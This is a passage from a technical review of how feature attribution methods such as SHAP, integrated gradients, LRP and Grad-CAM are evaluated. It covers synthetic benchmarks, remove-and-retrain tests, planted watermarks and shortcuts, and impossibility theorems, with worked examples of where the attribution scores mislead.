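| 10,000 | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 174 seconds |

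A nonzero score for an unconnected pixel could come from either the value function or estimation error. Observational SHAP can credit an unconnected pixel that is correlated with connected ones. Under interventional SHAP, the exact score for such a pixel is zero, so any other score is an estimation error.

Estimation error is the likelier explanation. Kar and colleagues used the standard SHAP library, whose usual estimators follow the interventional rule. More samples also reduced the problem, whereas credit from correlations between pixels would settle at a fixed value as the samples increased. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they don't report which of the library's estimators they used, and 37 percent is still far from zero.

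They blame SHAP's treatment of the network as a black box, but a black-box method can give an unconnected pixel a score of exactly zero every time if it compares pairs of inputs that differ only in that pixel. Kernel SHAP instead estimates the scores of all 784 pixels together by regression, so random error caused by influential pixels can spread to unconnected ones.

The 47 percent also depends on the threshold, which Kar and colleagues do not report, and on what share of all pixels had no connection. If about half were unconnected, choosing pixels at random would give a similar figure.

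Their alternative uses a logic solver to find a set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's output, where dropping any pixel would break the guarantee. Such a set never includes an unconnected pixel. For the networks with two-valued weights, the set contained between 98 and 214 pixels on average and took about three to eight minutes to find. The set does not rank the pixels or show how much each one matters.

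The wiring test detects only credit given to pixels that cannot affect the network's output. It misses credit given to connected pixels that have no effect on a given prediction, and it cannot show whether SHAP overlooked relevant pixels.

### Tables with a known distribution

Most networks have no weights of exactly zero to check attributions against. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) instead uses inputs whose distribution is known. Its software, XAI-Bench, generates features from, for example, a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation. The software can then use the distribution's formula to calculate how the unknown features vary given the known ones, without estimating this from data. This lets it obtain reference Shapley values for a trained network and compare each method's scores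 with them.

The table shows results for a network trained on a nonlinear function of features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR estimates observational SHAP. Faithfulness is the correlation between the features' scores and how much the output changes when each feature is treated as unknown and filled in using the others.

| Method | Correlation with reference Shapley values | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
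| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SHAPR came out ahead partly because Liu and colleagues calculated the reference values with the observational rule, which can credit features the model ignores. The software can also calculate interventional reference values, which they recommend when the goal is to explain the model itself.

Not every measure separated good methods from bad ones. Monotonicity, which checks whether the effects of features added one at a time follow their ranking, gave SHAP 0.537, LIME 0.517 and random scores 0.525.

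Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation between features rose. For a linear function with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9, but at a correlation of 0.99 LIME's score had dropped by as much as 90 percent. Part of this drop comes from how faithfulness is measured. When features are that strongly correlated, the others predict each one to within about 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations. The expected change in output is therefore the feature's weight times the small part of its value that the others don't predict, which differs from input to input. LIME's attributions mostly reflect the weight alone, so LIME could describe the linear function well and still score low on faithfulness.

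### Irrelevant features and moving signals

*ChaosMining* (2024) tests whether attributions can pick out a few useful features among many useless ones. In its basic setting, the label is a mathematical function of a few features, and 100 others are pure noise. The researchers rank the features by attribution and count how many of the useful ones appear at the top. Plain gradients did better than integrated gradients, feature ablation and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The researchers did not test SHAP or LIME.

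Gradients probably have an advantage here because they do not depend on how far a feature is from its baseline. Suppose a network has learned f = 3x₁ + 0.05x₂, where x₂ is noise. For the input (0.01, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.03 and 0.05, so it ranks the noise first. The gradient gives 3 and 0.05 for every input. Both methods describe the network correctly, but only the gradient's ranking matches the key.

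All four methods scored better when the network predicted better, but they may not explain accurate networks more faithfully. ChaosMining checks attributions against the features that determine the label, so the score depends on both the network and the attribution method. If a network relies on noise it has memorised, a faithful attribution would mark that noise as important and score worse.

In another experiment, the researchers pasted small photographs onto larger backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the photographs. Both the networks and the attributions did better when the photograph was always in the centre than when its position varied.

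*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) isolates the effect of position. Each of its BlockMNIST images has two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with no information about the label. When the digit could be in either block, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks in every image. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The researchers call the first result feature leakage because information about where the digit appears in other images leaks into the explanation of each image.

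Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure the signal in the top and bottom blocks of an image. If the signal can appear in either block, a network may learn f = x₁ + x₂. When the signal is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, the gradient is (1, 1), because adding a signal at the bottom would also change the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1, 0). If the signal is always at the top, the network can learn f = x₁, and both methods give (1, 0).

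The gradient would mislead someone who wants to know where in this image the evidence the network used is. But it correctly shows that the network is sensitive to the empty place, and Zhou and colleagues would count attribution to either block as legitimate.

### Changing the inputs of a trained network

The most direct way to check an attribution is to compare it with how the trained network behaves. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) remove or change one part of an input and use the resulting change in output as that part's true importance. This measure therefore stays valid when the network is inaccurate or uses a shortcut.

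Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept the altered inputs realistic by building on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with separate beaks, wings and other parts. Its training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is still within the training distribution. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and the outlines into time series. They also made tables in which each feature has evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and defined a feature's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step of 0.01.

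On the tables, plain gradients scored 0.98 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The high score for plain gradients was almost guaranteed, because a one-step change is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01.

A larger change can give a very different key. The label in these tables depends on whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

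exceeds 0.6. For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.77. Lowering each feature by one step reduces it by about 0.00006, 0.0028 and 0.0014, respectively, since the first curve is flat at x₁ = 1. For a network whose output rises smoothly with this sum, the key therefore ranks x₁ last. Yet lowering x₁ to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.27 and change the label, which no change to x₂ or x₃ alone could do as strongly.

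The ranking of methods on the silhouettes depended on the measure. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest similarity, at only 0.38, and LIME had the lowest, at 0.29. LIME scored 0.93 and gradients 0.50 on a measure of how well a method separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where chance is 0.5. LIME divides the image into patches first, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it did not distribute credit correctly among the bird's parts.

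Removing one part at a time also fails when either of two parts would be enough. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a bird has a certain beak or certain wings, and the bird has both. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, so the key gives both an importance of zero. The Shapley value, with removed parts as the baseline, gives each ½. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests that remove features in sequence have the same weakness, since the first of the two to be removed always appears useless.

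### Removing features and retraining

Most datasets do not include examples with parts missing, so removing a feature usually creates an input unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed this problem with a method called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It ranks the inputs of every example by attribution, replaces the top-ranked share with uninformative values, trains a new network on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Retraining makes such altered inputs familiar to the network. If accuracy still falls steeply, the removed inputs contained information that the remaining ones did not provide.

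The trouble is that the new network need not use the same features as the old one. Suppose the label equals x₁, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, x₃ is noise, and the original network is f = x₁. Compare two rankings:

- The first ranks x₁ ahead of x₃ and x₂. Since the network uses only x₁, this is a correct ranking, with the last two tied.
- The second ranks x₁ and its copy x₂ ahead of x₃, as observational SHAP would.

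When the top feature under either ranking is removed, a retrained network uses x₂ instead and its accuracy stays at 100 percent. Removing the top two features under the first ranking still leaves x₂, so accuracy remains at 100 percent, but under the second ranking it leaves only noise. ROAR would therefore score the second ranking higher, even though the original network ignores x₂. According to the paper that introduced ROAR, accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone.

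On Liu and colleagues' simulated wine data, SHAPR agreed most closely with the reference Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945, but its ROAR score was 0.549, compared with 0.698 for random scores. Higher is better on both measures.

Neighbouring pixels in an image are partly redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR (remove and retrain) test on CIFAR-10 in which removing the pixels chosen by DeepSHAP or integrated gradients did not lower accuracy until 70 percent of all pixels were gone. Methods with smoother maps did better. The researchers suspected that smoothness itself was the reason, so they blurred their own method's maps, and it then scored similarly to the smoothest methods. A retrained network can infer missing pixels from their neighbours when the gaps are scattered, but not when the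 gap is solid. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues to the correct answer. For example, if an attribution method traces the outline of each digit, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of that digit.

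ROAR is therefore better suited to questions about the data. For example, retraining without certain measurements can reveal a lot about whether someone could stop collecting them. Checking an explanation of an existing network requires testing that network.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot settle

All these experiments concern particular networks and methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

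- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem is about using a method's scores to infer how the output would change if one feature moved within a chosen distance of its present value. It has two conditions:

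1. The feature is continuous, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to values outside the chosen neighbourhood. For SHAP with training data as the baseline, a single training example outside is enough.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

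Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, and decides by any rule based on the scores. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models of the first kind, that the rule identifies them correctly, and specificity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

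The proof constructs models that differ near the input but have the same scores. With one feature, for example, let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, let the input be 0.1, and consider changes to the input of up to 0.2. The first model is f(x) = x. Its output at the input is 0.1 and its average output is 0, so its score is 0.1. The second model is f(x) = −x up to x = 0.3 and then falls more steeply, with a slope of about −2.63. Its output at the input is −0.1 and its average output is −0.2, so its score is also 0.1. A small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The scores match because the steep part, which lies outside the neighbourhood, lowers the second model's average.

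The same construction works for a score of zero, so a zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem as stated does not cover such rules, because each has only two values, applied or not applied. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can also be zero when a rule helps alongside some rules and does equal harm alongside others.

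The theorem is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that misleading models exist in the class but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and tested whether the attribution scores predicted which way the output would move and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were sometimes much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance. The image test was demanding because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read an attribution map by its larger regions.

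Attribution methods can still answer some questions. Completeness guarantees that SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline among the features. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores also show its local behaviour. For any model with a gradient at the input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

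For larger changes, the user can try them. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that evaluates the model at n random values of a feature within a distance δ, to find out whether its output stays at zero or reaches at least ε somewhere. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

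1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a probability of 92 percent. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect an effect of this size more than 90 percent of the time. The user also has to decide beforehand which features to change and by how much. An attribution can help with that choice, even if its scores cannot replace the test.

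## Do attributions change when only the training data change?

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and training procedure, but a watermark predicts the label in one network's training data and not in the other's. If the first network has learned to use the watermark, the two networks' attributions for the same watermarked test image should differ. Any difference must come from the weights they learned in training.

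Researchers who compare attributions for networks trained on different data have to confirm that the networks rely on features differently, since different training data do not guarantee it. They also need to train several networks per dataset, because changing the random seed alone can change attributions.

### The same pictures with different labels

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They paired each of ten objects with each of ten scenes, making 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, roughly chance, but slightly raised the scene network's accuracy. Replacing the scenes with grey had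 the opposite effect.

A good method should therefore give the object's pixels much more attribution for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the attribution methods. It makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer by weighting that layer's outputs by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through ReLU units, gave similar maps for both networks.

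Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with a dog in the pictures of one scene class for the first classifier, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests identifies them, but it becomes less useful as it appears in more classes, and useless once it appears in all ten. When the dog appeared in up to six classes, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more classes, the loss was at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed these accuracy losses. The other attribution methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog for all ten classifiers.

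In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a scene left the network's outputs almost unchanged. In over 80 percent of pictures, most methods still gave the dog's region much more attribution than it had before the dog was added. Only Grad-CAM and plain gradients did better. Yang and Kim therefore questioned the common practice of multiplying attributions by pixel values. However, they kept only positive scores, which may exaggerate the problem. If half of the dog's pixels raise the output by 5 and the other half lower it by 5, the dog as a whole has no effect, but its positive scores add up to 5.

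### Missed signals and false alarms

A network that names objects and one that names scenes do different tasks, but people more often need to know whether a network doing its intended task has learned a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

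They measured reliance by adding the signal to pictures that a network had put in other classes and counting how many the network then moved to the class with the signal. They called a network spurious if more than 85 percent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 percent moved for every signal.

They then compared attribution maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The table shows the results for networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the planted signal.

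| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

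The second row shows false alarms, where the maps partly match the tag even though the network does not rely on it. On dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

The last row concerns users who do not suspect a tag and inspect only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert these users. But the similarities are low for three of the four methods, so the maps of the two networks did differ. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the tag without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. A user with only one network would also have nothing to compare its map with. No method reliably detected a blurred background used as the signal, even on images that contained it.

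The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When participants saw SmoothGrad maps, their median rating for the spurious network was 3, whether or not they knew that it might rely on a spurious signal. When they saw only predictions, the median was 4. Only participants who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses, clearly rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2.

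*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with a planted patch. The model often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM could not highlight a patch that was not in the picture, so the researchers searched the training images for the cause.

### Differences that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measure is hard to interpret. In their test with ideal and random heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.

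They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether it came from a spurious or a clean network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks of each kind to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on integrated-gradients heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Planted signal | Simple 2D shapes, all images | Simple 2D shapes, unaffected images | Coloured 3D shapes, all images | Coloured 3D shapes, unaffected images |
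| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 99% | 98% |

Here, "unaffected" images lack the signal and come from classes that the signal did not predict. People could see no sign in these heatmaps that a network was spurious, but the classifier recognised spurious networks from them better than chance, and almost perfectly for the 3D shapes.

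Attributions therefore change with the training data, though not necessarily by assigning more importance to the signal. A network trained with an easy cue, for example, may learn the shapes less thoroughly, which would alter its heatmaps for every image. The classifier also had 140 labelled networks to learn from, half of them trained with the signal it had to detect, whereas someone looking for an unknown shortcut in one network has no such examples.

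### A watermark in three training sets

*Feature salience* (February 2026), by Oliveira and the XAI-TRIS creators Clark, Wilming and Haufe, describes a larger experiment of this kind. The experiment tested whether the watermark in the well-known horse photographs stood out in attribution maps because the network relied on it or just because it was a watermark.

They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a pale, translucent logo with text over the upper part of some of them. The same photographs went into three datasets:

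- **Confounded:** 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats have the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- **No watermark:** none of the photographs have it.

For each dataset, they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random initialisations. The table shows how well the networks ranked dogs above cats in new photographs, as AUROC × 100, where chance is 50.

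| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark, because their performance fell by 13 points when it no longer predicted the label. Their performance fell less on photographs without a watermark, probably because its absence shifts all the outputs in the same direction without changing their ranking. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

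Relying on the watermark was appropriate for the confounded data. In those photographs, the watermark multiplies the odds of a dog by 4, and its absence divides them by 4. An ideal classifier would therefore raise its log odds of a dog by 2 ln 4, or about 2.8, when someone adds the watermark. For the balanced data, the ideal change is zero.

### Attributions with and without the watermark

The researchers made a watermarked and an unmarked copy of every test photograph and applied five attribution methods to both: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients), Deconvolution, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution passes signals backwards through the network and keeps only the positive ones.

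They divided the average absolute attribution of pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area's pixels get as much attribution as the average pixel. The watermark covers 12 percent of the pixels, so the ratio would be about 8.3 if the area received all the attribution.

The table shows the average ratios for cats. The edge filter and the raw pixel values do not depend on the network, so each has the same ratio for all three training sets.

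| Method | Watermarked, confounded training | Watermarked, balanced training | Watermarked, no watermark in training | Unmarked, all training sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
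| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Most ratios are near 2 with the watermark and near 1 without it. Every method attributed slightly more to the watermark after confounded training than after balanced training, but attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained without any watermarks. Placing the watermark at random positions led to similar results.

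Across all three training sets, whether the test image contained the watermark explained from 45 percent (Deconvolution) to 67 percent (LRP-ε) of the variance in the ratio. When the researchers compared only confounded and balanced training, the choice of training set explained 2 to 3 percent. They conclude that attributions depend mainly on salience, meaning how much a part of the test image stands out, and very little on what the network has learned, though they add that informativeness and novelty may still have some influence.

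### Does salience explain the result?

A user with only one attribution map can't easily tell whether the network relies on the watermark, because the ratio is 1.89 for a network that does and 1.72 for one that has learned to disregard it. This similarity doesn't mean that the attributions are nearly independent of the network.

The 2 to 3 percent understates the effect of training because it is calculated from marked and unmarked images together. Unmarked images have ratios near 1 whatever the training data, and the gap between them and the marked images makes up most of the variance. Among the 720 marked cats alone, the choice between confounded and balanced training explains about 11 percent of the variance for integrated gradients and 19 percent for LRP-αβ, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The scores are averages over five networks, so the difference would be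 harder to see with only one.

#### Bright pixels

Integrated gradients multiplies the network's gradients by each pixel's distance from a baseline, here black (zero), so a pixel that becomes twice as bright gets twice the score if the gradients stay the same. The watermark brightened its area, which raised the ratio for raw pixel values by 44 percent. The ratio for integrated gradients rose by 67 percent in the balanced networks, so brightness alone could account for much of that increase.

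Three of the five methods share this property: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. Gradient SHAP with a single black baseline estimates the same quantity as integrated gradients, and LRP-ε gives attributions close to the gradient times the pixel value in a ReLU network. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods.

The researchers tested the role of brightness by inverting the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures did not change, and new networks reached almost the same accuracy. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same after confounded and balanced training, while Deconvolution still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

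The watermark is equally visible under both codes, so for these three methods "salience" mostly means a high stored pixel value. Inverting the code also changes the zero baseline from black to white. A pale watermark differs little from white, so an attribution that measures distance from the baseline should assign it a lower score. The baseline therefore matters as much here as it did in AttributionLab.

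#### Scores without signs

A network can be sensitive to individual pixels in the watermark's area even if the watermark as a whole doesn't affect its output. Suppose the output is x₁ − x₂ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels in that area and x₃ comes from the animal. If the watermark adds 1 to both x₁ and x₂, the output stays the same. With integrated gradients, the watermark correctly raises the score of x₁ by 1 and lowers the score of x₂ by 1. If the scores' signs are dropped, these changes no longer cancel, and the watermark can appear important.

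The balanced networks may do something like this if they use the watermark's pixels as suppressors. The signed sum of the watermark's contributions would show whether they cancel, which the ratio does not show.

#### Networks that had never seen a watermark

The high ratios after training without watermarks may be partly faithful. Those networks' scores fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced test data and to 84.7 on confounded data, so the watermark affected their outputs. The larger drop on confounded data suggests that the watermark tended to push predictions towards "cat", since most watermarked photographs there were of dogs. An attribution method should show this effect, even though the networks never learned a relation between watermarks and labels.

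The same explanation does not work for the balanced networks, because their performance barely changed. These networks are better evidence of false alarms, although the problem with signs still applies.

The researchers could have measured reliance on the watermark more directly by comparing each network's output for the same photograph with and without it. AUROC shows whether the watermark disrupts the ranking of a whole test set, but not how much it changes one prediction.

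#### Methods outside the experiment

The experiment did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP. Both usually score whole patches of an image, so if a patch matched the watermark, opposite effects within it would cancel before either method assigned a score. Their results would also depend on the choice of patches and on what replaces them when they are removed, so the ratios may differ from those in the experiment.

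The researchers used one type of convolutional network and the attribution methods' default settings, which are a reasonable choice for a study of common practice.

### Changing the lightness of whole images

A second study in *Feature salience* altered the lightness of images instead of adding a watermark, which has sharp edges. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and gave the networks separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded data, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the baseline data, every image had the same distribution of lightness.

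| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Baseline test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness, and their performance fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when it stopped predicting the label. Yet the lightness channel's share of attribution looked much the same for all three kinds of network. This share depended mainly on the test image and was higher for lighter images.

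Deconvolution was the exception. After confounded training, but not after the other kinds, it attributed more importance to lightness in both darkened and lightened images than in baseline ones. A method that tracks what the network relies on should behave this way, although Deconvolution had hardly distinguished confounded from balanced training on the watermarked cat images.

The lightness study addresses several objections to the watermark study. The networks relied on lightness too strongly to dismiss this as a small effect, and the results could not come from the edges of a logo. Unfamiliar images also had less effect, since the baseline networks lost only about 2 points on altered images. However, the researchers compared the score distributions by eye and did not calculate how much variance the training data explained. They noticed that the scores of dark and light images lay further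 apart after confounded training, especially for LRP-αβ.

The objections about brightness and signs remain, and the one about signs may be more serious here. A network can detect overall lightness by adding a tiny weight to every pixel. In a linear model of a 224-by-224 image, if half of the lightness weights are 0.003 and half are −0.003, evenly brightening the image does not change the output. If 0.0003 is then added to every weight, brightening the image by a third of the scale, which is the average difference between the lightened and darkened photographs, raises the output by about 5. If the output is in log odds, that can move a prediction from 8 to 92 percent.

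The average size of the weights is still 0.003, because half of them grew by 0.0003 and the other half shrank by the same amount. For an evenly lit image, the sum of the absolute attributions therefore stays the same, while the signed sum rises from zero to a large value. Trained networks are more complicated, but the example shows that a network can come to depend strongly on lightness without any change in the measure the researchers used.

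### The same brain scans with different targets

If attributions depended only on the test image, the map for a given image would stay the same when a network learned to predict something else from it. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested this with about 45,000 unaltered brain scans. They trained networks to predict measures of different brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after correcting each measure so that it reflected only its own region. Removing a network's target region from the scans made its predictions almost useless, so the networks relied on that region.

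SmoothGrad consistently marked the correct region. The scans were the same for every target, so its maps must have depended on what the networks had learned. Grad-CAM often missed the region, although it had done best in Yang and Kim's comparison. LRP marked many regions unrelated to the target and did disproportionately well on the lateral ventricles, which are large and have high contrast. This is consistent with salience influencing LRP.

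On ordinary photographs the ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad less well. Siegel and colleagues conclude that researchers need to validate a method on the kind of data they plan to explain. Their result also limits how far the watermark study generalises, because that study did not test SmoothGrad or plain gradients, neither of which multiplies by pixel values.

### Actors' names in film reviews

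Researchers can control a planted feature more finely in text, because they can replace one name with another and leave the rest of a review unchanged. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. They then measured how much the model relied on these names by swapping names in about 10,000 test reviews.

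The model classified 84 percent of positive reviews correctly with the original name, 97 percent with the "good" actor and 54 percent with the "bad" one when names were planted in 0.3 percent of the training reviews. When the share rose to 1 percent, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. A cue that was right 80 percent of the time and appeared in 0.1 percent of reviews per actor still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

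Eshuijs and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that a few attention heads in the late layers responded to the planted names and pushed the output towards a label. To check this, they took positive reviews with a random name and replaced the signals these heads received from an early layer with the signals produced by the bad actor's name. Accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent. It was 64 percent when the review actually contained the bad actor's name, so this path carried more than half of the shortcut's effect.

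Eshuijs and colleagues used these findings to build an attribution method that traces the heads' decisions back to individual words. Their experiments are also useful for judging other methods, since the credit a method gives a name should rise with the name's effect on the predictions. They report that Bastings and others had earlier planted artificial words as shortcuts and found that the success of attribution methods varied with the type of shortcut and was highly sensitive to the methods' settings.

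### When the data change but the model does not

A watermark could be recorded in a table as a single column, m, equal to 1 if a photograph has the watermark and −1 if not. This avoids the problems with brightness and cancelling pixels. An ideal logistic model of the confounded cat and dog data would add m ln 4 to its log odds, while an ideal model of the balanced data would give m no weight. For a watermarked photograph, interventional SHAP would give m a score of 1.39 for the first model and zero for the second, so its scores would distinguish the two models.

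Observational SHAP might not, because its scores can change with the data even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model ignores the watermark and outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for every cat, using a column that identifies the animal. In the confounded data, 80 percent of watermarked photographs show dogs, so learning that a photograph has a watermark raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. For a watermarked dog, the watermark's score is

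½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15.

If 80 percent of the cats and 20 percent of the dogs had the watermark instead, the score would be ½(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15, even though the model and the photograph are the same. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves more generally that a feature a malware classifier never uses can get a positive score with one dataset and a negative score with another.

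Researchers who retrain a model on altered tables need to use the same background data to explain the old and new models. Otherwise, a difference in SHAP scores could come from the background data alone.

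## What have attributions shown about networks trained on real data?

Ordinary datasets have no known correct attributions to check against. When an attribution highlights a surprising part of a photograph or table, researchers need further evidence to show whether the model relies on that part. They can edit the input, test the model on data from another source, or retrain it. The best-known cases differ in how much of this evidence exists and in whether anyone suspected a problem before seeing the attribution.

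### A source tag on pictures of horses

The PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark contains 9,963 photographs from Flickr. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC contest overlooked these tags for many years.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a pretrained neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on the photographs and were very accurate on the test set. LRP marked the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it mainly marked the corner with the tag.

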